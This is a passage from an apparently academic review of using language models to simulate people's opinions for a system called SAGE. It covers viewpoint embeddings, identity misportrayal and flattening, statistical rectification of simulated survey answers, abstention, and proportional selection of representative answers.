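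Coding gets around this with human judgement. Researchers write a codebook of topics and stances, train several people to apply it, and check that they agree. An answer might get the codes "against conscription" and "burden on carers". Researchers can then put the share of answers with each code into the same formulas they use for survey answers. The codebook reintroduces the researcher's framing, but other researchers can recode the original texts with a different codebook. Ma and colleagues think that language models, with careful prompting and validation, can approach the reliability of trained human coders.

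Another method is to ask people whether they agree with a text, as the platforms Remesh and Polis do. A person who wants something to be legal will notice if the text calls it "illegal". However, every new text needs new votes, and people also endorse bland statements that reveal little about their views.

Some researchers instead ask raters to guess whether a person or a model wrote a text. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that studies treat raters' failure to tell the difference as evidence that a simulation is valid. For SAGE's purpose this is weak evidence, because a simulation of someone who supports the army can sound entirely human and still express pacifist views.

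### Embeddings that track agreement

Viewpoint embeddings are meant to predict endorsement from text alone, by placing two answers close together if the same people would endorse both. Kraiczy and colleagues use them for routing.

Blair and colleagues explain the failure of ordinary embeddings by dividing the similarity between two texts into a part that comes from stance and values and a part that comes from wording and style. For a given statement, let Δ_S be how much more similar the agreeing text is than the opposing text in stance, and Δ_T the same difference in wording. The comparison then depends on

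margin = Δ_S + λΔ_T

where λ is the weight on wording. A positive margin means that the agreeing text correctly comes out closer. Ordinary cosine similarity sets λ to 1. In the example, the scores of 0.82 and 0.87 might be made up of 0.40 for stance plus 0.42 for wording, and 0.10 plus 0.77 (the split is invented). Then Δ_S is 0.30, Δ_T is −0.35, and the margin is −0.05, which is the wrong answer. Halving the weight on wording gives 0.30 − 0.175 = 0.125, which is right.

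Nobody can read the two parts directly from an existing embedding, so Blair and colleagues train the model on cases where the two parts conflict. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions on each of 2,000 political and social issues. GPT-4o then rewrote opinions from this collection, once with the same stance in new words and once with the opposite stance in nearly the same words. Blair and colleagues prove that if the wrong text is closer in wording on average in such examples, any weight from 0 to just below 1 gives a lower expected loss than a weight of 1. They stop training early so that the model doesn't start to treat similar wording as a sign of disagreement.

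They tested the result on statements and votes or ratings from 1,462 participants in 11 online discussions and surveys. The model had to predict which of two statements a participant preferred, given something that participant had written. They also used 875 hard cases of the "legal" and "illegal" type. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50.

| Embedding model | Real preferences, before | Real preferences, after | Hard cases, before | Hard cases, after |
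|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 68.6 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 26.7 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 61.1 | 6.3 | 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 | 58.6 | 8.2 | 27.4 |

The gains on hard cases are large, but GPT-4o wrote those cases with the same instructions as the training examples. On real preferences, the best model improved by only 3.4 points. It did slightly better on the campus protests (from 65.8 to 67.5 per cent), the subject of Kraiczy and colleagues' political simulations, and clearly worse on universal basic income (from 69.2 to 61.9). So when routing treats two answers as close, the people concerned may well see them differently. Blair and colleagues also tested only the order of a participant's preferences and did not establish how close two answers must be to count as the same view.

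Kraiczy and colleagues say the embedding model they use was fine-tuned on human preference datasets. But Blair and colleagues say they trained the general model on synthetic examples and used human votes to evaluate it. They used human votes for training only in a separate method, which learns a simple adjustment to the embedding for one topic at a time. This method was much more accurate, at 77.6 per cent on real preferences, and needed only about 50 labelled comparisons to overtake the general model. It can't be applied to a user's new prompt, though, because there are no votes to train it on.

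Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, trained a general model on human agreement. They took the votes of 40,280 users on 59,986 debates at Debate.org and turned each vote into a statement that the user agrees or disagrees with the debate's title. Training moved statements held by the same users closer together in the embedding space, and moved apart statements that contradicted each other or that opposing users tended to hold. On debates kept out of training, the share of correctly ordered statements rose from 38 to 67 per cent.

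Predicting individuals remained hard. The model guessed which side a user would take in a new debate 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always picking the more common side. Predictions were more accurate on religion and philosophy than on sports and games, and for users with longer voting records. The data comes from one platform with mostly American content.

In this embedding, support for abortion rights lies near disbelief in God, because many of the same people hold both views. This makes the embedding useful for finding like-minded people, but less useful for checking whether a set of answers covers all the reasons people give, since two quite different reasons can lie close together if they appeal to the same people.

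### Members, outsiders and models

An answer can take the right position and still sound like an outsider's idea of the speaker. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested for this with 3,200 human participants and 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, both race and gender, age, or disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models were also told to answer as a member. Each source gave 100 answers per identity to each question.

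One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. Two more asked for views on political topics where the groups were likely to differ. For race and gender, there were also tasks such as explaining whether a message is offensive. Wang and colleagues used six measures, based on word overlap, semantic similarity and positions on a five-point scale, to test whether the models' texts were closer to the members' or the outsiders'. With four models, there were 24 comparisons for the question about life in the group and 48 for the two political questions.

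On life in the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On politics, the figures were 32 of 48 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White people. There was no such pattern in the tasks about messages. Wang and colleagues call this first harm misportrayal. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. A SAGE user who asked about conscription could get a simulated blind citizen who relates every opinion to blindness.

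The proposed explanation is that online text rarely records who wrote it. When a text does mention an identity, the writer may well be an outsider describing the group. White people, for instance, seldom mention being White. A further experiment supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, since people's names often appear next to what they write. The answers for Black men and women mostly moved closer to those of real members, though not all the way and not with every model. Names made less difference for White men and women.

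The second harm, flattening, appeared in all four models and on nearly every measure of variety. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the scale's five points. Asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often described people ignoring their pronouns. Real non-binary participants brought up complications; one, for example, uses both "he" and "they". Wang and colleagues argue that flattening is especially harmful to groups that others have long portrayed as all alike. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem. GPT-4 became incoherent at a temperature of 1.4, and its answers were still less varied than people's on every measure except the rarity of its words.

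They also object to any prompting by identity, because it treats identity as what makes people differ. For a developer who only wants a wide range of ideas, prompting with descriptions of random individuals, with details such as pets and favourite meals, generally worked at least as well as prompting by identity.

The counts probably overstate the evidence for misportrayal, because all six measures score the same texts. Several also use ordinary semantic similarity, which can reflect wording rather than opinion. For flattening, the positions on the scale are not quite comparable, because participants rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models'. But the measures taken directly from the texts also show flattening, so that finding looks secure.

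The study used only demographic prompting, and all four models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues argue that newer models trained in the same way will have the same problems, which is plausible, but the study did not test current systems. A simulation built from someone's own statements should be less likely to misportray that person, because the model has evidence of how they talk. Consistent with this, Sorensen (2025) found in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that grouping people by the values behind their earlier judgements predicted their judgements far better than dividing them into the same number of demographic groups.

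### How alike models' answers are

Flattening within a simulated group may partly reflect a general tendency of language models to repeat the same answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth. Developers therefore can't rely on using several models to make a simulation pool varied.

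Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity score of 0.8 means little without a comparison. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. This is a known problem with semantic similarity, which partly measures whether two texts respond to the same question. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues collected passed the threshold two to three times as often, so the shared question does not explain all of their similarity. Neither study collected answers from people, so it is unknown how much of the remaining similarity is peculiar to models.

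Counting ideas gives a clearer result. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, compared with 90.2 per cent of answers from 43 of the open-weight models in the original project. The newer models may seem more varied partly because some of them offered several metaphors in one answer. Among their answers that settled on one, the river's share was 85.1 per cent.

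Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so this result is close to a worst case. The models also had no person to imitate, and changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety. Detailed descriptions of 1,000 different people might also increase the variety of answers in a simulation pool. The risk for SAGE is that all 1,000 simulated people use the same few arguments about conscription and differ only in which side they take.

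### Training that restores variety

Instruction tuning seems to be part of the cause, and it also appeared to narrow the range of answers in SimBench. Sorensen found that current instruction-tuning methods make models repeat the same answers when many are valid, and make them worse at matching the distribution of human answers and at adopting a particular person's judgements. Models without this training do better on all three but follow instructions poorly.

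Spectrum Tuning is Sorensen's attempt to get both. It trains a model on more than 40 datasets in a common format. The model has to infer from context what kind of source to imitate, such as a single person's ratings or a whole population's answers, and then produce outputs as that source would. It learns to spread its probability over the answers the source could give.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compares the method with pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the same models, on tasks from data sources not used in training. On multiple-choice tasks, its models assigned higher probability to the real answers than the pretrained versions did in 14 of 15 comparisons, and tied in the other. Their probabilities were also the best calibrated in nine of 15 cases. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 30 per cent chance turn out right about 30 per cent of the time.

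Free-text answers, which SAGE needs, improved less. The method matched the pretrained models in 28 comparisons, beat them in four and lost in one. It therefore mostly restores an ability that the pretrained models had and instruction tuning damaged. That would still be useful in a simulation pool, where models also have to follow instructions. But, as with the trained model in the Megastudy, the method may give the restored variety of opinions to the wrong simulated people.

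### What a valid test would need

The questions would have to be new, because a model may have memorised the results of published surveys during training. Hullman and colleagues list such memorisation among the threats to validation. Real people would answer the questions in their own words, and the developer would simulate the same people without access to their answers. Ma and colleagues point out that researchers have few datasets of this kind, because most surveys include only an occasional free-text field.

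Each participant could then rate several answers without knowing their sources. These should include one from the participant's own simulation, one from somebody else's simulation, and one the participant wrote a few weeks earlier. Suppose participants endorse their own earlier answers 90 per cent of the time, their simulation's answers 80 per cent of the time, and answers from another person's simulation 72 per cent of the time. Simulating the participant rather than somebody else would then raise the endorsement rate by only 8 percentage points, out of a possible 18.

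Testing for misportrayal requires raters who belong to the group. They would read a mixture of texts by members, outsiders and simulations, and judge which ones a member had written. They should not judge by whether they agree with a text, since a pacifist veteran is still a veteran even if most veterans reject pacifism. Length and spelling could reveal which texts are simulated, so researchers should keep all texts to a similar length and correct typing errors before the rating begins.

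None of these ratings would detect flattening, because each person may endorse the answer simulated for them even if all the simulated answers are nearly identical. To detect it, coders who don't know which answers are simulated would have to list the distinct reasons in the real and simulated sets. If 100 people give twelve reasons for or against conscription and their simulations give only five of those, a SAGE reply can't show the user the other seven, even if each person finds their own simulated answer accurate.

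## Correcting simulations with a small number of real answers

Tests like these measure how far simulated answers are from real ones, but don't correct the error. Statisticians can correct it with a method called rectification, which uses a small set of real answers to estimate the error in a larger set of simulated ones and remove it. This works for percentages and averages, though the gain is usually small. The main obstacle for SAGE is that rectification needs real answers to the same question, and none exist for a prompt that a user has just typed.

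### Two ways to justify simulated data

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of defending a conclusion drawn from simulated people. Some researchers show that simulations matched real people in an earlier study, then use simulations alone on a related question. Others collect some real answers to the new question and use them to adjust the simulated result, an approach called statistical calibration.

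Past success is weak support for trusting a simulation, because it can also produce effects that people don't show. Hullman and colleagues cite a project that reran 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people.

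Hullman and colleagues, drawing on an econometric analysis by Ludwig and co-authors, give two conditions under which simulated answers could simply replace real ones. One is that the model's training data must not contain any of the questions to which the researcher wants to generalise. Outsiders usually can't check this, because the companies behind the largest models rarely release their training data.

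The model's errors must also not distort the quantity the researcher wants to know. For example, a simulation can get the national total right but exaggerate the gap between conservatives and progressives. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90 per cent accurate led to 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. To confirm that the errors don't distort the result, a researcher would need the real answers, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

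### Validation for a particular use

Whether a simulation is good enough therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) distinguishes three properties and links each to a use. A simulated sample has predictive validity if its answers match the real answers of the same individuals, which matters for filling in a person's missing answers. It has distributional validity if its answers have the right average, spread and shape. It has substantive validity if it preserves the relationships an analyst wants to study, such as differences between age groups. The paper does not combine these into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and a good result on one property could hide a bad result on another.

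In a test of four language models on a 2024 Eurobarometer survey about artificial intelligence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest error for individual respondents, but the others sometimes came closer to the real spread of answers. Conventional statistical models trained on the real answers predicted individuals better than any of the language models, but their predictions varied far too little. Several language models put age and education groups in roughly the right order on general attitudes to AI but got the levels wrong. All four had particular trouble with attitudes to specific uses of AI at work.

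A single SAGE reply can depend on all three properties. "Six of ten simulated residents favour service" needs distributional validity, and "younger residents worry more about losing a year" needs substantive validity. If a user can ask for the views of people like a particular neighbour, the reply also needs predictive validity. None of the three covers the range of reasons people give, which is what SAGE needs most. Checking that range requires the free-text tests described earlier. The Eurobarometer test also took its profiles from real respondents, so it can't show whether a pool contains the right people.

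### Rectification, step by step

Suppose a pool has 1,000 simulated people, and 70 per cent of them say yes to conscription. The developer also recruits 100 real people from the same population, asks them the same question, and simulates each of them without using their answer. Of the 100 real people, 58 say yes, while 68 of their simulations do.

The simulations were therefore 10 points too high for the people whose answers are known. Assuming that they were about as wrong for the rest, the developer subtracts 10 points from 70 and gets a corrected estimate of 60 per cent. In general,

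estimate = mean(ŷ) over the pool + mean(y − ŷ) over the real people

where y is a real answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and ŷ is the simulated one.

The estimate's precision depends on how often individual pairs disagree. Suppose 20 of the 100 do. In 15 of them the simulation says yes and the person says no, and in five it is the other way round, which gives the net difference of 10. The variance of these differences is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. The variance of the simulated answers in the pool is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so

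SE² = 0.21/1,000 + 0.19/100 = 0.00211

and the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. Using only the 100 real answers would give 58 per cent with a standard error of 4.9 points (SE² = 0.58 × 0.42/100 = 0.00244). The ratio of the two squared errors is 1.15, so the simulations add about as much as 15 more respondents would. The 95 per cent confidence interval still runs from 51 to 69 per cent. Simulating more people hardly helps, because most of the error comes from the 100 pairs. Even a pool of a million would make the 100 real answers worth only 128.

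Starting from the recruits' real answers gives the same estimate. In the simulations, 68 per cent of the 100 recruits favour conscription, against 70 per cent of the pool, which suggests that the recruits happened to be a little less favourable than the population. Adding those two points to their real 58 per cent gives 60 per cent. A constant bias in the simulations does no harm, because it affects both simulated figures equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

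It also suggests that the adjustment needn't be made in full. If the simulations only roughly track who says yes, part of the two-point difference is noise. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced in 2023 and later refined, therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ (lambda):

estimate = mean(y) − λ × [mean(ŷ) over the real people − mean(ŷ) over the pool]

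With a weight of 0, the simulations have no effect, and a weight of 1 gives the calculation above. The best weight in this example is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 59 per cent and makes the 100 real answers as informative as 146 would be without simulations. In the table, the number of disagreeing pairs varies and the other figures stay the same.

| Disagreeing pairs | Standard error at full weight (points) | 100 answers are worth, at full weight | 100 answers are worth, at the best weight |
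|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 219 | 245 |
| 14 | 3.9 | 161 | 189 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 115 | 146 |
| 30 | 5.6 | 78 | 114 |
| 40 | 6.4 | 59 | 102 |

With 30 disagreeing pairs, the simulations are poor enough that the developer would do better to discard them than to use them at full weight. Using the best weight avoids this problem, but a developer has to estimate that weight from the same 100 people, so the results in the last column are slightly better than a developer should expect.

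With a very large pool and the best weight, n real answers combined with simulated ones give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) real answers alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers to the question. A simulation that gives everybody the majority answer adds nothing, however accurate it is, because its answers don't vary from person to person. The item-mean critique therefore applies here. If the R² of 5.28 per cent in Ahn and colleagues' analysis of Twin-2K-500 held for a typical question, 100 real answers would be equivalent to about 106. This estimate is rough and may be too low, since their measure also counts errors in the average, which rectification removes. A simulation that captured everything stable about people's deviations (an R² of 61.2 per cent) would raise the figure to about 258.

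Rectification is reliable only if the real people are a random sample of the population that the pool represents, or a sample that the developer can reweight to match it. It therefore doesn't account for the views of people who ignore surveys.

### The gains in practice

The gains so far have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report a study in which Broska and co-authors added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough real answers to estimate the bias reliably might be just as satisfied using those answers alone.

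*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested rectification on three survey questions, with 100 real answers to each. The first asked Americans what they had eaten in the past day, to estimate average energy intake. The second asked whether people lived better than their parents had at the same age, and the third asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major cases. Four fairly small language models simulated the respondents in four ways. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value.

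| How the answers were simulated | No correction | Full weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic description | 55.6 | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Description based on past answers | 50.8 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Model trained on earlier rounds of the survey | 34.7 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| Model trained on other surveys | 86.2 | 19.1 | 3.5 |

Most of the fall from as much as 86 per cent to around 5 per cent or less comes from the 100 real answers. The weight on the simulations averaged only 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. A fairer test of the simulations is to compare the results with those from the 100 answers alone. By that test, the simulations at the best weight added the equivalent of between 1 and 14 respondents, depending on the question and the method. At full weight they made every estimate less precise.

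In *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, a presentation on the same research, Gligorić explains why the gain on diet stays small. Women in their late sixties with similar weight, the same ethnicity and no special diet eat very different amounts, and the models can't distinguish between them.

Correcting the overall figure can also make a group's figure worse. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated diets by the same correction, the error fell for six of seven groups, for example from 13.9 to 8.7 per cent for men, but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent for women. A SAGE reply that reports people of call-up age separately would need a separate correction for them. If they are a tenth of adults, 100 adults recruited at random will include only about ten of them, and the standard error for ten people can be as high as 16 percentage points.

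Researchers can also train the simulator on real answers, but they need different answers to correct it. A model trained on someone's answer will match that answer unusually well, so the measured error would be too small. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 real answers about diet between training and correction in different proportions. The error was lowest when 20 per cent went to training. Larger shares for training made the estimates more precise, but also more biased and less predictable.

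*Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) treats this division mathematically and proposes that training should reduce the variance of the errors rather than their average size, because the later correction removes any constant error. For example, a simulator that is exactly 10 points too high for everyone is easier to correct than one that is right on average but unpredictably wrong about individuals.

Krsteski and colleagues advise using most of the real answers for correction when the goal is a single number. If someone instead wants the best simulator, for example to ask follow-up questions, they recommend training on the available answers. SAGE is closer to this second case because its users read what the simulated persons write, and rectification doesn't change those texts.

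Researchers must also choose which questions to put to real people. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) define a question's rectification difficulty as the variance that remains when the simulations are given the best weight. The number of respondents should be proportional to the square root of this difficulty, so a question that is four times as difficult gets twice as many people, if both questions matter equally and cost the same. They tested this on Twin-2K-500 and a large American election survey. Adding simulations to an evenly divided human sample cut the mean squared error by only 3.6 and 1.5 per cent, respectively. Also moving respondents to the questions with the highest predicted difficulty raised the reductions to 11.4 and 10.5 per cent.

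The best weight for the simulations was zero for 26 of the 68 questions in the first dataset and 40 of the 133 in the second, so the simulations added nothing for those questions. They were least informative on polarised subjects such as vote choice, Ukraine and Gaza, where the model gave the same answer for nearly everyone.

*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It trains a model on how answers change from one kind of respondent to another, which reportedly reduced the amount of real data needed by 53 to 69 per cent across five public surveys. That saving is judged by how closely the simulated distribution matches the real one, so it isn't directly comparable with the gains in precision above.

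### Prompts that nobody has answered

All of these methods need real answers to the question being asked. A SAGE system has to reply within seconds, so it can only use a correction from similar questions that people have already answered.

The simplest correction is to subtract the average error on earlier questions. If simulated support was 8 points too high on average across 50 earlier questions about defence, a developer would correct a simulated 70 per cent to 62. But if the error varied between questions with a standard deviation of 12 points, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 86 per cent. Simulating more people wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about how wrong the simulations are on this question.

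Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, offer a more careful way to borrow. An ordinary confidence interval narrows as the number of answers grows, so a large simulated sample produces a narrow interval around the wrong value. In their illustration, the true share is 40 per cent and the simulated one is 60. With about 18 or more simulated answers, the interval no longer contains the truth. They therefore choose how many simulated answers to use by checking past questions. The interval is

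share ± z × s × √(C/k)

where k is the number of simulated answers, s is their standard deviation, z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, and C is a factor above 1 that widens the interval. For each k, they count how often the interval would have missed the real result on past questions, and keep the largest k before misses become too frequent. To end up with at most 5 per cent, they allow only 2.5 per cent on the past questions, because those surveys contain sampling error too.

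The selected k is roughly the number of real people whose answers would be as informative as the simulation. If k were 25, a simulated share of 70 per cent would have a margin of at least 18 points, even with a pool of 1,000 simulated people. The proven coverage can fall short of the target by up to √(2/m), where m is the number of past questions. With 200 past questions and a target of 95 per cent, the guaranteed coverage is about 85 per cent.

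The method assumes that the past questions and the new one are independent draws from the same collection of questions. For SAGE, this means that the prompts users type must resemble the questions with known answers in subject, in wording and in how badly the simulations do on them. Existing surveys are unlikely to meet this condition, because they cover topics like military spending at length but contain almost nothing about personal decisions such as whether to invite an estranged brother to a wedding. A prompt about something that happened this morning may resemble no past question. Evidence that the difference matters comes from *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which found that even its best specially trained models struggled, particularly on unseen questions.

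Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over questions. Suppose 90 per cent of questions are easy and their intervals always contain the truth, while the other 10 per cent are contested and their intervals contain it half the time. Overall coverage is then the promised 95 per cent, but a user who asks a contested question, such as one about conscription, gets an interval with only a 50 per cent chance of containing the truth. Calibrating each subject separately would help, but it would leave fewer past questions for each.

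Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a model on old questions to predict rectification difficulty from the wording of new ones. The predicted ranking correlated with the real one at 0.73 on Twin-2K-500 and 0.48 on the election survey. A developer can use this ranking to decide which simulations to distrust, but not to tell whether their estimates are too high or too low. The researchers' method still collects real answers before it estimates anything.

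A developer could make the assumption more plausible by taking a random sample of users' actual prompts, removing personal details, and putting them to a panel of real people. The past questions would then come from the same source as the new ones, at least until users' concerns changed. This would be expensive, since 200 prompts with 100 answers each require 20,000 real answers. For a question that many users ask, such as the one about conscription, the developer could correct the figure using real answers to that question instead of relying on past questions.

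### Considerations in free text

Rectification adjusts a number, such as an average, so it can't correct a consideration like "a year in uniform would leave my father without a carer". Krsteski and colleagues used free-text answers for their diet question, but they could convert every meal into calories.

The share of people who endorse a consideration, however, is a number, so real answers can correct it. A developer could show 100 real people a sentence stating the consideration, ask whether they agree, and put the same question to simulations of those people. Suppose 30 per cent of the whole simulated pool agree, as do 28 of the 100 matched simulations and 40 of the real people. The matched simulations are 12 percentage points too low, so the corrected share is 42 per cent. A reply could then include an estimate of how common the concern is, even though a simulated person first expressed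 it.

Correction only works for considerations already on the list. If no simulation mentions carers, correction will not add them. Asking real people an open question is a better safeguard, and it doesn't take many people. If 5 per cent of the population would raise a given reason when asked, the chance that none of 100 randomly chosen people raises it is 0.6 per cent (0.95^100).

The reply also has to reflect the corrected percentage. If the pool is 70 per cent in favour and the corrected figure is 60, a slate of ten should probably have six supporters instead of seven. The developer could do this by giving each simulated opponent more weight, as pollsters do with under-represented groups. That assumes the simulated opponents object for the same reasons as the real ones. If the simulated opponents all cite the cost but some of the real ones are pacifists, the extra place goes to another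 objection about cost and the slate still includes no pacifists.

### When to decline

A system should not claim that a reply represents a population without good evidence. If even the smallest simulated samples miss too often on past questions, Huang and colleagues' method selects a sample size of zero and gives an interval from 0 to 100 per cent, which supports no claim about the population.

In less extreme cases, whether the system should answer depends on what the reply would claim. An interval from 52 to 88 per cent supports "most people favour service" but not "about 70 per cent do", and one from 45 to 81 per cent supports neither. The system may also have reasons to decline that the interval doesn't reflect, such as having no past questions close to the prompt, or no comparison of simulations of the chosen population with its real members. It also shouldn't report a majority if the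 simulated majority changes sides when the prompt is reworded.

When the system declines, it can still offer the considerations as points worth thinking about, without saying how many people hold them or implying that the list is complete. Someone making up their mind may still get much of the value. But a strict rule about when to decline would often apply to divisive moral and political questions, where simulations tend to be weakest, so SAGE might end up claiming to represent people mainly on subjects where they largely agree.

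Abstaining also changes how a developer should count errors, because the error rate that matters to users is the one among replies that make a claim. Suppose a developer guarantees that a system will be wrong on at most 5 per cent of prompts, counting abstentions as safe. If the system abstains on 40 per cent of prompts, its error rate on the other 60 per cent could reach 8.3 per cent (5 ÷ 60).

The prompts on which the system abstains are good candidates for a real survey, much as Ye and Yoganarasimhan would assign more respondents to difficult questions. But the developer also needs to survey real people on some of the prompts that the system answers. Otherwise, the set of past questions would no longer resemble the prompts that users type, and the developer couldn't tell if the system's claims had stopped being true.

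## Mathematical results on choosing a few simulated people to represent many

A SAGE system can query only a few simulated people per prompt, so it would have to choose whose answers to collect even if every simulated person answered exactly as the real one would. Kraiczy and colleagues define what makes a selection representative, give a fast selection rule, and prove how well the chosen people represent everyone else. Their guarantees depend on how accurate the simulations are for every person in the pool, which their experiments don't test.

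### Why only about ten

In the political simulations, an answer is two or three sentences long, or roughly 60 words. A pool of 1,000 would therefore produce about 60,000 words for a single chat reply, while ten answers would produce about 600. Ten is only an example, since no theorem determines the number, and the experiments use slates of three to ten.

The choice itself also has to be fast. The selection rule already existed, but the published algorithm took a number of steps that grows as k²n⁴, where n is the number of people in the pool and k is the size of the slate. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, that is about 100 trillion steps. The version by Kraiczy and colleagues grows as n² log n, which is roughly ten million steps for the same pool. The rule's inventors have since published a similarly fast version. The approach in *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), which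 fills a proportional slate with newly written statements, is also slow because it needs many calls to a language model.

### What makes a slate representative

Kraiczy and colleagues treat every answer as a point in a space where nearby answers appeal to the same people. Viewpoint embeddings are meant to provide such a space. Each person is also a point, located at their ideal answer. A group can be any set of people in the pool, whether or not they share an age, a party or any other label.

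In a pool of 1,000 with ten places, each place corresponds to 100 people, so 100 people who agree have a claim to one answer and 200 have a claim to two. The difficulty is to say what "agree" means when no two answers are identical. Kraiczy and colleagues use a requirement called metric proportional justified representation plus (mPJR+), which He, Vollen and Elkind (2026), in *Check, Please*, adapted from the theory of committee elections. A slate satisfies it if the following holds for every whole number ℓ from 1 to k, every answer c that is not on the slate, and every group S with at least ℓn/k members. At least ℓ answers x on the slate must satisfy

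min d(vᵢ, x) ≤ max d(vᵢ, c)

Here vᵢ is the position of person i, d is distance, and the minimum and maximum run over the members of S. The left-hand side is the distance from a selected answer to the closest group member, and the right-hand side is the distance from the omitted answer to the furthest group member.

For example, suppose 200 of the 1,000 people object to conscription because they look after relatives, and all 200 are within a distance of 0.3 of one answer about carers. If the slate omits that answer, it must contain two others that are each within 0.3 of at least one of the 200. A group that agrees more closely gets a stronger guarantee, because the distance on the right is smaller.

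The words "at least one" make the requirement weaker than it may seem. The two answers can suit different members of the group, and the other members may find both a poor fit, although by the triangle inequality no member can be more than 0.9 (three times 0.3) from either answer. A stricter axiom would require at least one person to be close to both answers, but He and colleagues point out that sometimes no slate can satisfy it. A slate that satisfies mPJR+ always exists, and Kraiczy and colleagues describe mPJR+ as the strongest such axiom known for this kind of problem.

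### Buying places with a budget

The Spatial Expanding Approval Rule (SEAR), which Aziz and co-authors introduced in 2024, always finds such a slate. It works like an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money.

1. Each person gets a budget of 1, and a place on the slate costs n/k. The whole pool can therefore afford exactly k places.
2. A ball starts to grow around every answer, and all the balls grow at the same rate.
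3. As soon as the people inside the ball of an unselected answer have n/k left between them, that answer gets a place and they pay for it.
4. The balls keep growing until the slate has k answers.

The slate always satisfies mPJR+ because of the budget. A group with ℓn/k members starts with enough money for ℓ places. Suppose the ball around some answer has grown to contain the whole group, but the rule has not selected that answer. The group must then have less than n/k left, so it has spent more than the price of ℓ − 1 places and must have helped pay for at least ℓ. Each of those answers was within the current radius of each group member who helped pay for it, as mPJR+ requires.

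### Six people and three places

Kraiczy and colleagues give an example with six people. Four share the same view, at the point (0, 0). One dissenter is at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Each person has one answer, located at that person's point.

K-means, a standard clustering method and the obvious choice here, fails mPJR+. It sorts points into k clusters and makes them as tight as possible, so it puts the four like-minded people in one cluster and each dissenter in a cluster of their own. The slate then gets one answer from each location. The four people make up two thirds of the pool, so they have a claim to two places. Because an unselected answer matches their view exactly, only answers at a distance of zero count towards that claim, and the slate has just one.

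Under SEAR, each place takes 6/3 = 2 units of budget, and each person starts with 1. The four people at (0, 0) fill two places immediately, which uses up their budgets. The two dissenters must combine theirs to fill the last place, so the balls grow until one contains them both. A ball around either dissenter's answer would reach the other at a radius of √2, or about 1.41, but a ball around one of the remaining answers at (0, 0) reaches both at a radius of 1. The dissenters' budgets therefore go to a third copy of the majority's view, and neither dissenter's answer appears on the slate.

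### Whether that is fair

This result is defensible because the two dissenting groups disagree with each other more than either disagrees with the majority, so if they must share one place, the majority's view is their best compromise. Proportional representation treats scattered minorities similarly. The k-means slate could also mislead a reader, who might see one answer of each kind and conclude that the three views were equally common.

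*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* aims to show users the range of views, but the SEAR slate makes all six people appear to agree when two of them disagree. The majority's share entitles it to two of the three places, but it gets all three, and the third copy of its view gives the reader no new information.

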